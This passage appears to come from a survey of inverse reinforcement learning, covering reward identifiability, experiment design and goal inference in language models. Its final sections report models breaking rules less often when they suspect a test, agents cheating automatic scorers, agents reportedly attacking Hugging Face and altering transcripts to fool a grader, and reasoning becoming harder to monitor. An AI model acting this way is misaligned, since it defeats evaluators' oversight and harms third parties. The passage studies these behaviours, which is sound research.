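In the example, the observer can compare the log-odds of moving from A when γ = 0.9 with the log-odds when the agent has only one choice. The log-odds are the logarithm of the ratio of the probability of moving to the probability of staying, and at γ = 0.9 they are 1.39. If they are still 1.39 when the agent has only one choice, v(A) and v(B) are equal and the agent has the habit reward. If they fall by 9 to −7.61, v(B) is higher than v(A) by 9/0.9 = 10 and the agent has the deposit reward. The log-odds of staying in B must change by the same amount. If they don't, no reward function fits both situations and one of the assumptions is wrong. For example,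 the agent may not have known that it had only one choice, or it may have recognised a test and adapted to it.

The theorem also requires the reward of each action to stay the same, which can fail even if the agent's wishes don't change. For the woman on her way to the village, stepping onto the plank was worth 0.9 whether she got 1 for crossing or 9 for falling in. Once the plank has rotted and gives way half the time, stepping onto it is worth 0.5 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. An observer who changes the transition function should therefore let the reward depend on the outcome. Changing the transition function can also separate the two goals, because a woman who likes falling in would be keener to use the rotten plank than the sound one.

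### How different the situations have to be

An observer can end the game after each step with a fixed probability, which changes the discount factor less drastically than ending the game after one choice. If that probability is one half, the agent receives the next reward only half the time, so a discount factor of 0.9 becomes 0.45.

At a new discount factor γ̃, the extra terms in the deposit reward no longer cancel. They subtract 9 for entering B and add 10 for leaving it one step later, which is worth 10γ̃ at the time of entry. The log-odds of moving from A are then 1.39 − 10(0.9 − γ̃), while under the habit reward they stay at 1.39.

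| Second discount factor | Moves from A, habit reward | Moves from A, deposit reward | Choices needed to tell them apart |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 0.80 | 0.0005 | A few |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.07 | A few |
| 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | About 15 |
| 0.89 | 0.80 | 0.78 | About 2,400 |

The last column gives the number of choices needed for the difference between the two predictions to reach two standard errors. In theory 0.89 works as well as 0, but with 0.89 the two sets of behaviour are so similar that the equations nearly repeat each other. Such a nearly singular system magnifies errors. To find v(B) − v(A), the observer has to multiply one measured change in log-probabilities by 89, so an error of 0.01 in that measurement becomes an error of 0.89 in the answer.

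Cao and colleagues recommend checking this in advance with the system's singular values, which measure how strongly the equations respond to different changes in the unknowns. The smallest singular value is always zero because of the constant. The ratio of the largest to the second smallest shows how much the system magnifies errors. This ratio is 2.8 when the second discount factor is 0 and 360 when that factor is 0.89.

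They didn't check whether the situations in their own experiments differed enough, and their condition is awkward to verify. Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, restated it as one that a computer can check before the observer has watched anyone. The coefficients of the equations form a matrix with one row for each pair of state and action and two columns for each state. Behaviour in the two situations fixes the reward, up to a constant, if and only if the matrix's rank (its number of independent columns) is one less than its number of columns.

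Random environments usually pass the rank test. All 100 trials with 18 states and 5 actions did, each with a rank of 35 out of 36. On a grid of 100 squares where the agent sometimes slipped to a neighbouring square, two different slip rates were enough to pass, and so were two discount factors with the same slip rate.

When the observer has only estimated the transition function, a tiny error can change the rank. Rolland and colleagues therefore give a safety margin. The true matrix is sure to pass if the second-smallest singular value of the estimated one is greater than

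ε √(2 × number of actions) × (larger discount factor)

where ε limits the error in the estimated transition matrices, measured by the spectral norm, a standard measure of a matrix's size. In the example, ε can be as large as 0.45 if the second discount factor is 0, but only 0.004 if it is 0.89. If moves fail one time in a hundred and the observer thinks they always work, the error is already 0.02.

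Some differences between goals never show in behavior, however many situations the observer tries. Suppose a farmer's state includes the weather, which he can't affect. Adding a reward for every sunny day doesn't change any of his choices, in any climate. Rolland and colleagues prove that an observer can't identify the reward from any number of demonstrators when the state includes such a variable. The ambiguity doesn't matter for predicting how he farms, but it would matter to someone helping him decide where to live.

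### Choosing what to show the demonstrator

An observer who can design the situations in which the demonstrator acts may need surprisingly few of them. Amin and Singh (2016), in *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, assume an optimal demonstrator with a reward for each state. No experiment can reveal the scale of these rewards, or whether the same constant has been added to all of them. They consider this ambiguity harmless, because reward functions that differ only in these ways lead to the same behaviour in every environment. They attribute the remaining ambiguity to the experiments and show how to remove it.

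Suppose the experimenter can make any action lead to any state. A knockout tournament first finds the best state. The agent chooses between pairs of states, and the preferred ones meet in the next round until only one is left. A second tournament finds the worst state. For each remaining state, the agent then chooses between staying there for good and a gamble that leads to the worst state with probability α and otherwise to the best. If the worst state counts as 0 and the best as 1, an agent that is indifferent at α = 0.3 values the state at 0.7. The experimenter finds the α at which the agent is indifferent by repeatedly halving the range, for all states at once. With 100 states and a precision of 0.01, this takes about 21 experiments, seven for each tournament and seven for the gambles.

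Real experimenters are more limited, so Amin and Singh also considered a maze in which the experimenter can only move walls. In one of their examples, an agent always takes the shortest path to square x, and that path passes through square y. The observer can't tell whether y is worth anything to the agent. If the experimenter moves the walls so that x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4, the agent goes to y, which shows that it values y.

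For such cases they propose a greedy rule, which picks the environment that will rule out the largest volume of reward functions whatever the agent does there. The rule needs only a logarithmic factor more experiments to get nearly as far as the best possible strategy. They tested their methods on a 10 × 10 maze where one square was worth 10, five were worth 1 and the rest nothing. With a single maze, even the best inference misjudged the reward of at least one square by more than 5.

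In *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Amin, Jiang and Singh also let the learner offer rewards. A person's total reward in each task is the sum of a private reward, which never changes, and the offered reward, which the learner knows. If the learner sets the tasks, it can raise or lower the offered reward for each state until the person's choice changes. If private rewards lie between −1 and 1, four tasks are enough to estimate each one to within 0.1, however many states there are.

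If the learner can't choose the tasks, it has to propose a policy for whatever comes up, and the person demonstrates the right one whenever the proposal falls short by more than ε. Amin and colleagues prove that with d unknown rewards their algorithm makes at most

2d(d + 1) log(4√d / ε)

such mistakes. For 10 unknown rewards and ε = 0.1 the limit is about 1,070, compared with four demonstrations when the learner sets the tasks. The real number may be far lower, but they also prove that in the worst case every algorithm makes a number of mistakes that grows at least in proportion to d. The person has to check every proposal, too. And the learner may never find out the reward. If the same task comes up every day, it can copy the first demonstration and make no further mistakes.

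These short searches depend on the demonstrator never making a mistake. If it chooses the wrong side once, the search discards the half of the range that contains the true value, and later answers can't recover it.

*Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning* instead assumes an entropy-maximising expert, whose choices are noisy, and a fixed list of environments. Its algorithm first collects demonstrations in each environment in turn, until its estimate of the reward is good enough to guide the choice of environment. It then picks the environment where a new demonstration should reveal the most about the reward. An environment scores highly if behaviour there is sensitive to parts of the reward that earlier demonstrations have left uncertain.

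After the first phase, the largest loss from using the inferred reward in any listed environment shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the number of demonstrations. Adding environments to the list lengthens the first phase but doesn't slow this rate. An environment outside the list may bring additional loss from parts of the reward that matter there but that no listed environment reveals. More demonstrations can't reduce that loss, so the list has to be varied enough to reveal those parts.

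When to switch phases depends on the unknown reward, so the theory can't determine it. The experiments used a third of the demonstrations for the first phase. Skipping that phase often worked better, although the guarantee then no longer applies. On 100 random mazes, the version without the first phase did as well after 20 demonstrations as taking the mazes in turn did after 100. It often picked mazes where the agent couldn't reach any goal. In an open maze like this, the expert wanders at random, which shows that it values all the ordinary squares equally.

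Both the guarantee and the experiments assume that the expert is optimal for its reward and that the observer knows how noisy the expert's choices are. If the expert is imperfect or the observer is wrong about the noise, the guarantee has an extra error proportional to how far the expert falls short of optimal. Collecting more demonstrations from the same expert doesn't remove this error. The experiments used only simulated experts and small environments.

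### Changing a place so that goals show early

Sometimes the observer wants to know the goal before the agent reaches it. In *Goal Recognition Design*, Keren, Gal and Karpas (2014) ask how to alter a setting so that an agent acting efficiently reveals its goal as soon as possible. They measure a setting by its worst-case distinctiveness, which is the longest stretch an agent can travel on an efficient route before its goal becomes clear.

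Suppose a woman lives in a town with a square grid of streets. The chapel is six blocks north and three west of her house, and the mill is six north and three east. She can walk six blocks north before she has to turn, so the worst-case distinctiveness is 6. If the town closes the first block of the street going north, she has to turn east or west at her front door, and the measure drops to 0, but both walks are still nine blocks long. Keren, Gal and Karpas reduce the measure the same way, by removing some of the available actions.

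This method requires no questions and no knowledge of the particular person, but it requires control over the setting, and everyone else loses the use of the street. It also relies on the list of goals being complete and the walker taking an efficient route. A woman who is out for the exercise might turn west and then go to neither place, and one who likes the eastern streets might take them to the chapel.

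### Using an inferred reward somewhere new

Skalse and Abate proved that a reward inferred in one environment has no worst-case guarantee in another. If the transition function differs at all, the feasible set from the first environment contains rewards at STARC distance 1, the maximum, in the second. The same holds if the discount factor differs at all, provided the agent's actions affect what happens. Both results hold for all three standard decision models, even if the observer has unlimited data and the right model.

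The habit and deposit rewards show how this happens. Their distance is 0 at γ = 0.9, but if the agent has only one choice, the habit reward favours ending up in B, the deposit reward favours ending up in A, and their distance is 1. A smaller change reverses the ranking only if the deposit is larger. At γ = 0.89, the extra reward for leaving B must exceed 139.

This is consistent with Cao and colleagues' theorem about two situations because the observers in the two results have different evidence. Skalse and Abate's observer has watched only the first environment. Watching the second as well would rule out either the habit reward or the deposit reward. Their result also concerns the worst reward in the feasible set, so limiting the size of the rewards helps here, as it does when the observer has γ slightly wrong. If no reward is larger than 10, the deposit can't be much larger either, and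 moving from 0.9 to 0.89 is safe in this example.

An observer who only wants to predict behaviour in a third environment may not need to identify the reward. Rolland and colleagues show that behaviour in the first two is enough if and only if behaviour in the third would reveal nothing more about the reward, and they give another rank condition to check this. They tested the condition on a grid where wind pushes the agent. The reward is never identifiable there, because the agent can't affect the wind. But after demonstrations under four wind patterns, demonstrations under more patterns revealed nothing new about the reward, and a reward that fitted all four gave the best policy under a new pattern.

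They found something similar in a standard economic model of a firm choosing how much to invest as its productivity varies randomly. The rank was 552, far below the 799 needed to identify the reward, but the two observed environments were still enough to predict investment when productivity was much more volatile.

### Asking the demonstrator

A question can replace a long series of experiments, and the observer can treat the answer as evidence like any other behaviour. Suppose the visitor to the orchard thinks the worker is equally likely to be thinning the fruit or clearing disease. The visitor asks, and the worker says he is thinning. If he would say this with probability 0.9 when it is true and 0.1 when it isn't, the visitor can now be 90 per cent sure that he is thinning. If the owner has ordered him to thin, he might say he is thinning with probability 0.6 even when he is clearing disease,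 and the same answer then raises the probability that he is thinning to only 0.9/(0.9 + 0.6) = 0.60.

Unlike behaviour, answers in the demonstrator's own words can also add a goal to the list. A visitor who has only thought of disease and sabotage may be told that apples grow bigger when there are fewer of them.

The observer still has to decide what to ask about. *Robots That Know What to Ask* (Merker, Walker and Bobu, 2026) describes a person teaching a robot to carry a cup of coffee across a table. The person keeps the cup upright every time but passes a laptop at varying distances. Either the distance doesn't matter to them, or they were too busy with the cup to think about it. The recordings are the same in both cases, and standard IRL assumes the distance doesn't matter.

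Their method measures how much each feature varies between demonstrations and compares this with simulated demonstrators who either pursue or ignore that feature. It picks the features that people probably neglected, and a language model removes those that are unlikely to matter for the task. The robot then says, for example, "I am uncertain about how to handle distance to the laptop", and asks for more demonstrations with this in mind. When it learns the reward, it gives the neglected feature little weight in the first demonstrations and a lot in the new ones.

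In simulations with four features, the demonstrators ignored one or two of them in the first ten demonstrations. The robot then generally recovered the reward faster from up to five targeted demonstrations than from demonstrations about randomly chosen features. There was little to gain when the neglected feature was the cup's height above the table, because a robot that attended to the other three features already kept the cup low.

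Merker and colleagues also tested the explanations on twelve people with a real robot arm. Before asking for new demonstrations, the robot gave no explanation, showed what it had learned so far, or named the feature it was unsure about. The table gives the average change in the true reward of the trajectories favoured by the learned reward, as a share of its full range.

| What the robot did before asking | Change in true reward |
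| --- | --- |
| Said nothing | −0.018 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 |

The difference between naming the feature and either alternative was statistically significant but small. Showing people the robot's behaviour was no better than saying nothing, so they apparently couldn't tell from watching it which feature it had got wrong. This is a small example of how hard it is to infer a goal from behaviour.

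The study doesn't test the hardest parts of the problem. The robot always named the right feature, so the study didn't test how well it can find that feature. The researchers had also told participants to care about all four features, so nobody was indifferent to the laptop, and the study can't show how well a question separates indifference from neglect. Part of the advantage may come from the learner giving extra weight to the named feature, which it couldn't do in the other two conditions. Outside the study, a feature that the language model wrongly removes never comes up in a question.

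### Checking an inferred reward before using it

A common check is to test a reward on held-out recordings, but this separates the candidates only if they predict different behavior in those recordings. If the observer fits a reward to half of the agent's moves between A and B and tests it on the other half, the habit and deposit rewards do equally well. Their predictions differ in the version with one choice, where a single move from A has a log-probability of −0.22 under the habit reward and −7.6 under the deposit reward.

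Such a test holds out a whole situation that the observer could have used for fitting, and it covers only the situations tried. If an agent behaves as predicted in all 20 new situations drawn at random from those that matter, it could still deviate in up to 14 per cent of all the situations that matter, at the 95 per cent confidence level. A correct prediction also doesn't prove that the inferred reward is right, as the grid experiments by Shah and colleagues showed.

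If the inferred reward is a short program or formula, people can also read it. In Rolland and colleagues' example, a firm's reward is its sales plus the value of the capital it already owns, minus what it invests. Anyone who knows about business can see that this makes sense, and would be suspicious if investment had a positive weight. Similarly, someone reading the deposit reward would ask where the agent's 8.39 for leaving B comes from. Requiring the firm's reward to be a combination of sales, capital value and investment also made it identifiable, which it hadn't been before.

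Reading an inferred reward program takes time and knowledge of the subject, and it gets harder as the program grows. It also reveals only what the program rewards. A reader who rejects the deposit reward does so because such payments seem unlikely, which is an assumption about the agent rather than something observed in its behaviour. In a car park that refunds a deposit at the exit, the reader would be wrong. Variable names can also mislead. A variable called "diseased" might measure how brown an apple is, and so include bruised apples.

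The observer can also report on the whole feasible set by stating which conclusions hold for every reward in it, since a list of the rewards would be useless to most people. For the agent that moves between A and B, the report could look like this.

| Question | Answer across the feasible set |
| --- | --- |
| Which policy is best at γ = 0.9? | Move to B and stay there, under every reward |
| What will it do if it has only one choice? | The rewards disagree |
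| Does it like leaving B? | The rewards disagree |

This keeps the reader from mistaking an arbitrary choice of reward for a finding, and it shows which experiment to run next. But the set depends on the assumptions behind it. If the observer has the wrong decision model or has left out the true goal, the set may be small enough to look convincing and still not contain the right reward. Large problems can also require a lot of computation, since the observer has to find the most and least favourable reward for each question.

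### Acting while several goals remain

A helper sometimes has to act while more than one goal is still possible. Suppose the helper doesn't know whether the orchard worker is thinning the fruit or clearing disease. The numbers below are invented.

| What the helper does | Value if he is thinning | Value if he is clearing disease | Worst case |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leaves one apple per cluster | 10 | −8 | −8 |
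| Pulls off only blemished apples | 4 | 10 | 4 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Pulling off only the blemished apples is useful in both cases, because a worker who is thinning would take those first. This option has the best worst case, so a cautious helper would choose it. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, generalise this to choosing whatever performs best under the least favourable reward in the feasible set. Their algorithm applies the rule to the choice between two policies.

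The rule does not use the probability of each goal, so it can select an action with a much lower average value. If the helper is 90 per cent sure that the worker is thinning, leaving one apple per cluster is worth 0.9 × 10 − 0.1 × 8 = 8.2 on average, and the cautious choice is worth 4.6. The cautious choice has the higher average only if the probability of thinning is below 0.75.

It can also fail to give a useful recommendation if the set is too large. Suppose an observer who knows only how the agent behaved at γ = 0.9 has to choose for it in A, with only one choice left. A large enough deposit makes moving arbitrarily bad, and a large enough reward for entering B, taken back on leaving, does the same for staying. The two options are then equally bad in the worst case. The observer has to limit the size of the rewards first, and the recommendation may depend on the limit. The paper on reward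 centroids mentioned at the start instead averages over a bounded part of the feasible set, so that one extreme reward can't decide the outcome, but this also requires choosing the bounds.

Sometimes the helper should ask about the goal before acting. If the two goals are equally likely, pulling off the blemished apples is worth 7 on average, and a helper who knew the goal could always get 10. A reliable answer is therefore worth 3, and the helper should ask unless the interruption would reduce the value by more than that. If the helper is already 99 per cent sure that the worker is thinning, the answer is worth less than 0.2, and the worker may prefer to be helped without being asked.

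Neither the cautious rule nor the average protects against a goal that nobody listed. The worker may want the blemished apples left on the tree until he can collect them for his pigs. In that case, the option that looks safest to the helper would annoy him. Pulling off a few apples and waiting to see how he reacts would risk little, and would reveal most mistakes of this kind before the helper had stripped the tree.

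## Applying the checks to language models

A language model writes text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. When it is the demonstrator, the state is the prompt plus everything written so far, the action is the next token, and the transition function adds that token to the text. *Insights from the Inverse* (Joselowitz, Majumdar and colleagues, 2024) describes models this way. A coarser description treats the whole reply as a single action, so each prompt is a one-step task. For an agent that also runs programs, the state has to include its files, and the observer no longer knows the transition function exactly.

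In some ways a model is an easier demonstrator than the orchard worker, because the observer can give it the same prompt a thousand times, or change one word and try again. But "reward" can mean two things. It can mean the training reward, which is the score a program gave the model's replies during training. The developers know this reward because they built the program. The observer may instead want to know what the model pursues now, if it pursues anything.

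Suppose a developer rewards polite replies, and every rude reply in training happens to contain a swear word. The trained model may avoid rudeness, avoid swear words, or agree with whatever the user says. All three would have scored well in training, but they differ when a user asks for an insult without swearing. An observer who has recovered the training reward still doesn't know which of the three the developer has trained.

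### Recovering a reward that the researchers chose

Researchers who choose a model's training reward can check an inferred reward against it, which they can rarely do with people. Joselowitz and colleagues trained two small models, with 70 million and 410 million parameters, to write less toxic text. A program that rates toxicity supplied the reward. They then treated each trained model's replies as expert demonstrations and the original model's replies as inferior ones. Their algorithm searched for a weighted sum of text features that scores the expert replies higher.

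The recovered rewards classified 500 test sentences as toxic or non-toxic with 84 per cent accuracy for the smaller model and 89 per cent for the larger. Accuracy here means agreement with the sentences' toxicity labels, not with the training reward. Both recovered rewards matched the labels slightly better than the training reward did, so neither can be identical to it.

The set-up also revealed much of the answer. The researchers paired non-toxic replies from the trained model with toxic ones from the original, so toxicity was the obvious difference between the two groups. An observer who didn't already suspect that the training was about toxicity wouldn't have sorted the replies this way.

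The algorithm produced 60 reward functions for the smaller model, one after each round of training. Eight of them classified sentences about equally well but assigned different rewards. Some penalised toxic sentences heavily, while others mainly rewarded harmless ones. All eight came from one model trained on one reward, so their differences only show what the algorithm couldn't determine. Joselowitz and colleagues instead see the variety as a strength, because it may reflect differences in human preferences.

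They also retrained the original models on the recovered rewards. The smaller model's rate of toxic replies was 12.4 per cent before training, 6.7 per cent after training on the original reward and 6.2 per cent after training on the recovered one. For the larger model, the rates were 23.7, 22.2 and 22.3 per cent. The larger model's results are weak evidence, because even training on the original reward had hardly changed its rate.

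Patel, Bou and colleagues (*Learning from Failures*, 2025) tried to reduce the ambiguity by concentrating on "failures", the pairs of replies that the current reward estimate ranks wrongly or can barely separate. They used four small models, 20,000 pairs of replies per model and a public toxicity classifier as the training reward. One version of the method uses toxicity labels to help find the failures, while the other uses only the estimate's own scores. The table gives their results for the maximum entropy form of IRL on one of the models. F1 measures classification performance and has a maximum of 1, and the distance is a form of STARC that ranges from 0 to 2.

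| Method | F1 | Distance from the training reward |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary IRL | 0.760 | 0.709 |
| Failures found with labels | 0.757 | 0.628 |
| Failures found without labels | 0.802 | 0.822 |

The version without labels classifies best but is furthest from the training reward. Patel and colleagues write that it came closest to that reward, which contradicts their own figures.

They also argue that stricter requirements on the failures shrink the feasible set, so the distance from the true reward can't grow. The set does shrink, but it may no longer contain the true reward. The method compares pairs of replies, one from the trained model and one from the original, and assumes that the trained model's reply is better. By chance, that reply will sometimes be the more toxic of the two. The true reward then scores the original model's reply higher, so the method counts the pair as a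 failure and corrects it by moving the estimate away from the true reward. This may have happened in the version without labels.

A recovered reward can still be useful for copying behaviour. A model retrained on the new method's reward gave toxic replies about 6 per cent of the time, compared with 9 per cent with the reward from ordinary IRL and 4 per cent with the training reward itself.

### Comparing a model with its earlier self

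Beigi, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *IR³*, use a decision model that is closer to how developers train. Developers usually reward a model's replies but penalise it for drifting too far from the original model. The best policy under that arrangement is

π_new(reply | prompt) ∝ π_old(reply | prompt) × exp(R(prompt, reply) / λ)

where λ is the strength of the penalty. If the old model chose every reply equally often, this would be the entropy-maximising demonstrator. Taking logarithms gives

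R(prompt, reply) = λ log [π_new(reply | prompt) / π_old(reply | prompt)] + c(prompt)

Behaviour does not determine the value of c for any prompt, just as it left one number per state undetermined for the agent that moves between A and B. The observer can therefore compare the rewards of two replies to the same prompt, but not the rewards of replies to different prompts.

Here are two models that choose between a polite and a rude reply, with λ = 1.

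| Model | Polite before training | Polite after training | Reward for polite minus reward for rude |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.39 |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

The two models now behave identically, so an observer who looked only at their present replies would infer the same preference for politeness in both. The comparison with the earlier model shows that training rewarded politeness only in the first. But someone who wants to predict the second model's replies shouldn't conclude from this that it is indifferent to politeness.

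Beigi and colleagues train a network to pick out the new model's reply from a group that also contains four replies by the old one. The network's learned scores are the recovered reward. They tested this on Llama-2-7B, a model with seven billion parameters, using five known reward models in turn. The rank correlation between recovered and training reward was between 0.81 and 0.89, and the two rewards agreed on 84 to 88 per cent of pairs. The paper's introduction gives the correlation as at least 0.89 throughout, but only one of the five reached that. When they trained the old model on the recovered reward, GPT-4 preferred its replies to those of the original trained model 46 to 49 per cent of the time, so the two models were nearly equal.

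The method is intended to detect reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing what the score was meant to measure. For example, a model may pad its replies because the reward model favours length. The method splits the recovered reward into many features and flags those that contribute more than two standard deviations above their normal amount in replies known to be hacked. Suppose a "repeats the question" feature normally adds 0.2 to the reward, with a standard deviation of 0.1, and adds 0.5 in hacked replies. It is flagged because 0.5 is three standard deviations above normal. A "helpful" feature that normally adds 2.0, with a standard deviation of 0.5, and adds 2.1 in hacked replies isn't flagged, even though it adds more to the reward.

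For hacks based on length, the method flagged 22 features, including restatements, needless caveats and list-like padding. It gave a hacked reply a higher hacking score than a clean one 86 to 91 per cent of the time, depending on the kind of hack, compared with 58 to 79 per cent for simpler detectors. But the method needs roughly 100 to 500 examples already labelled as hacked, and Beigi and colleagues acknowledge that this limits its use against hacks nobody has anticipated. They also say they need only a reward that explains the change in behaviour, not the exact training reward.

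### Values borrowed from a theory of people

Developers of commercial models rarely publish the training reward. *Cognitive Models Can Reveal Interpretable Value Trade-offs in Language Models* (Murthy, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) therefore starts from a psychological model of polite speech. That model assumes a Boltzmann-rational speaker who cares about informing the listener, making the listener feel good, and seeming to strike a particular balance between the two.

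Suppose a friend's cake deserves one star out of five. If the speaker calls it "terrible", the friend assigns probability 0.8 to one star and expects 1.2 stars. If the speaker calls it "not amazing", the probability of one star is 0.3 and the expected rating is 2.2 stars. The model scores information by the logarithm of the probability the friend assigns to the true rating, and kindness by the expected number of stars. "Not amazing" therefore scores 0.98 lower than "terrible" on information and 1 higher on kindness. A speaker who doesn't care about appearances will prefer "not amazing" if kindness has at least 0.98 times the weight of information.

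Murthy and colleagues gave such scenes to models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had them choose from eight phrases, and inferred the weights from their choices. To check the method, they told the models to be informative, kind or both. The inferred weights moved in the expected directions, and further than they do when people get the same instructions. On held-out data, the fitted weights had an average squared error of 0.03, compared with 0.06 for random weights.

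They also followed two open models through training. The weights changed most in the first quarter, and the choice of starting model seemed to matter more than the feedback data. This is another reason not to equate a model's current values with its training reward.

The check shows that the method can detect an assigned goal. It is weaker evidence about what a model does without instructions. In one version of the task, the question was what a fictional speaker would most likely say, and a model could answer by predicting people without valuing anything itself. The three values also come from studies of humans, and Murthy and colleagues accept that other values may describe language models better.

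The table shows how the four studies treat the conditions of the transparency assumption. Where a known reward was available, comparing the inferred reward with the known one tests several conditions at once, so a mismatch doesn't show which conditions failed.

| Condition | Joselowitz and colleagues | Patel and colleagues | Beigi and colleagues | Murthy and colleagues |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
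| True goal is a candidate | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |
| Goals predict different behaviour | Tested, often fails | Tested, mixed result | Partly tested | Tested with assigned goals |
| Decision model is right | Assumed | Assumed | Matches the training method | Partly tested |
| Observer knows what the model knew | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Partly tested, by asking what the phrases mean |
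| Model ignores its audience | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed | Assumed |

The reason for the last entry is that the method has no term for the researchers, who are the language model's actual audience. The politeness model does have a term for what the listener thinks, but that listener is the friend with the cake.

### Whether there is a goal at all

IRL returns a reward function even for a garden gate. MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, instead ask how far a goal helps to predict what a system does. They take a candidate goal, consider entropy-maximising agents with that goal at every level of competence, and pick the level that predicts the behaviour best. For a single decision the score is

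goal-directedness = max over β of the average of [log π_β(a | s) − log(1 / number of actions)]

The second term is what random guessing would achieve, so a system that acts at random scores 0.

In the paper's example, a mouse has cheese on its left or its right and goes towards it with probability 0.8. The best prediction also gives this probability as 0.8, so the score is 0.8 log 0.8 + 0.2 log 0.2 − log 0.5 = 0.19. A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores log 2, or 0.69, which is the maximum for two actions. A mouse that always avoids the cheese also scores 0.69, because under this measure pursuing the opposite goal is equally good evidence of purpose.

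The score depends on which outcomes the observer considers. A mouse that always goes left gets the cheese half the time and scores 0 for cheese, but 0.69 for being on the left. The gate that is open four times out of five scores 0.19 for being open, the same as the first mouse scores for cheese.

If the reward can depend on a language model's own words, any model that always gives the same reply to the same prompt gets the maximum score, because a reward for writing exactly that reply predicts it perfectly. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that scoring a model on its own text would reveal little. The observer has to pick an outcome that the text affects, such as whether a program runs or whether a user changes their mind.

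Even then, the measure can't separate means from ends. An agent's actions today can affect next week only through their effects on tomorrow, and MacDermott and colleagues prove that the measure must therefore score goals about tomorrow at least as high as goals about next week. Easy goals also score low. If half the squares on a grid count as success, reaching one is little evidence that the agent was trying to.

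A low score can also come from a lack of ability. Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, describe a measure by Everitt and colleagues (2025) that accounts for this by comparing a model's performance with what its abilities would permit. Suppose a model can do each of three steps 90 per cent of the time when asked for that step alone. It should then complete all three about 73 per cent of the time. If it does so only 40 per cent of the time, its ability at the separate steps doesn't explain the shortfall.

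Arghal and colleagues had GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, navigate to a goal square on fully visible grids. The model made more wrong moves on larger grids and those with more walls. Rotating or mirroring a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task and not to details of the layout. When a locked door blocked the way, it always fetched the key first.

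They then removed the door, which made the key useless. The model still picked up the key in 17 per cent of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards the key. IRL could explain this with a small reward for keys. But the model may have thought it needed the key, since its instructions explained keys and doors, or it may have been following a habit from other puzzles. If it misunderstood the task, it should ignore the key once an observer tells it plainly that there is no door.

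Arghal and colleagues trained probes, small programs that read a model's internal activity, to find out what the model represents. The probes recovered a rough map with the approximate positions of the model and the goal, and the model's moves were broadly consistent with that map. This evidence helps with the condition about knowledge, because a wrong move that makes sense on the model's own map isn't evidence of a different goal. Arghal and colleagues doubt that IRL could identify a language model's goal from behaviour alone, even when the observer designs the situations, because the proofs require an agent that maximises utility and generalises perfectly. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (2025) objects more broadly that behavioural measures fail when goals are vague or several agents interact.

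### When the model suspects a test or scores itself differently

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, which tests AI systems for deception, studied whether language models behave differently when they think they are being watched. The models' written reasoning often showed that they suspected a test. They covertly broke rules less often when the researchers strengthened this suspicion and more often when the researchers weakened it.

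Suppose a model breaks a rule in 10 per cent of the cases it takes to be real and 1 per cent of the cases it takes to be tests. If it recognises 80 per cent of tests, researchers will measure a rate of 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 10 = 2.8 per cent, but the rate in real use will be 10 per cent. They could look only at runs where the reasoning doesn't mention a test, but a model may recognise a test without mentioning it.

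An evaluator's criterion for success can also differ from the one a model acts on. METR, an organisation that measures what AI agents can do, estimates a model's time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need for tasks that the model completes half the time. In June 2026 it estimated GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon at 11.3 hours, 71 hours or more than 270 hours, depending on how it scored runs in which the model cheated. METR considers its measurements above 16 hours unreliable, but the gap is still large.

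If the model's criterion is to pass the automatic check, a run in which it cheats is a success. An evaluator whose criterion is to solve the problem as intended counts the same run as a failure and may attribute it to a lack of ability. Counting the run as a pass is also misleading, because the model may have avoided the problem instead of solving it. An observer who wants to know the model's criterion should keep these runs separate, because the two criteria predict different behaviour in them.

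### Inferring a motive from written reasoning

In July 2026, OpenAI's agents attacked the AI company Hugging Face during a security evaluation. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) considers two possible motives, stealing the answers to the agents' tasks and finding out how the scoring program worked. METR judged that the second was the main one.

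The main evidence is that the agents already had a way to produce the answers, so they would have gained little by stealing them. Their written reasoning also showed that they expected the scorer to check how they got an answer, and many of their tasks were impossible to solve in the intended way. Before the attack, they had worked together mostly on ways to get past this check, and that work led to the attack.

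According to METR, OpenAI hadn't implemented the check. An observer who knew this but didn't know what the agents believed would see them ignore answers that would have passed, and might conclude that they wanted to harm Hugging Face. An observer who sees a man walk past an open café, without knowing that he thinks it is closed, makes the same mistake.

Another part of the record is harder to interpret. Some agents took part in experiments that risked failing their own tasks but produced information for the others. This could mean that they valued the group's success, but some of them believed they had already disqualified themselves by seeing an answer. An agent that already expects to fail may take such risks whatever it values. Agents that still expected to pass would be better evidence, because they were risking that pass.

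Written reasoning can distinguish between motives that lead to the same action. An agent that stays out of an attack may object to it, or may be busy with its own task. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning*, on the forum LessWrong, quotes a passage in which one agent called another's conduct malicious and decided not to participate.

However, an agent may also expect its reasoning to be read. The agents thought the scorer would read their transcripts and looked for ways to alter them. METR found that about 7 per cent of the transcripts it evaluated contained alterations, all small, such as a record showing a different command from the one the agent had run. METR had about 1,300 transcripts with unedited reasoning, which were so long that it had to leave much of the reading to AI agents it describes as often unreliable.

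OpenAI reported in September 2026 that its models' written reasoning had become harder to monitor. The effect on an inference depends on what the observer finds. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that a model has some hidden goal, and that its reasoning would mention the goal 60 per cent of the time if it had it and seem to mention it 5 per cent of the time if it didn't. If the reasoning contains no mention, the probability falls to

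0.1 × 0.4 / (0.1 × 0.4 + 0.9 × 0.95) = 0.04.

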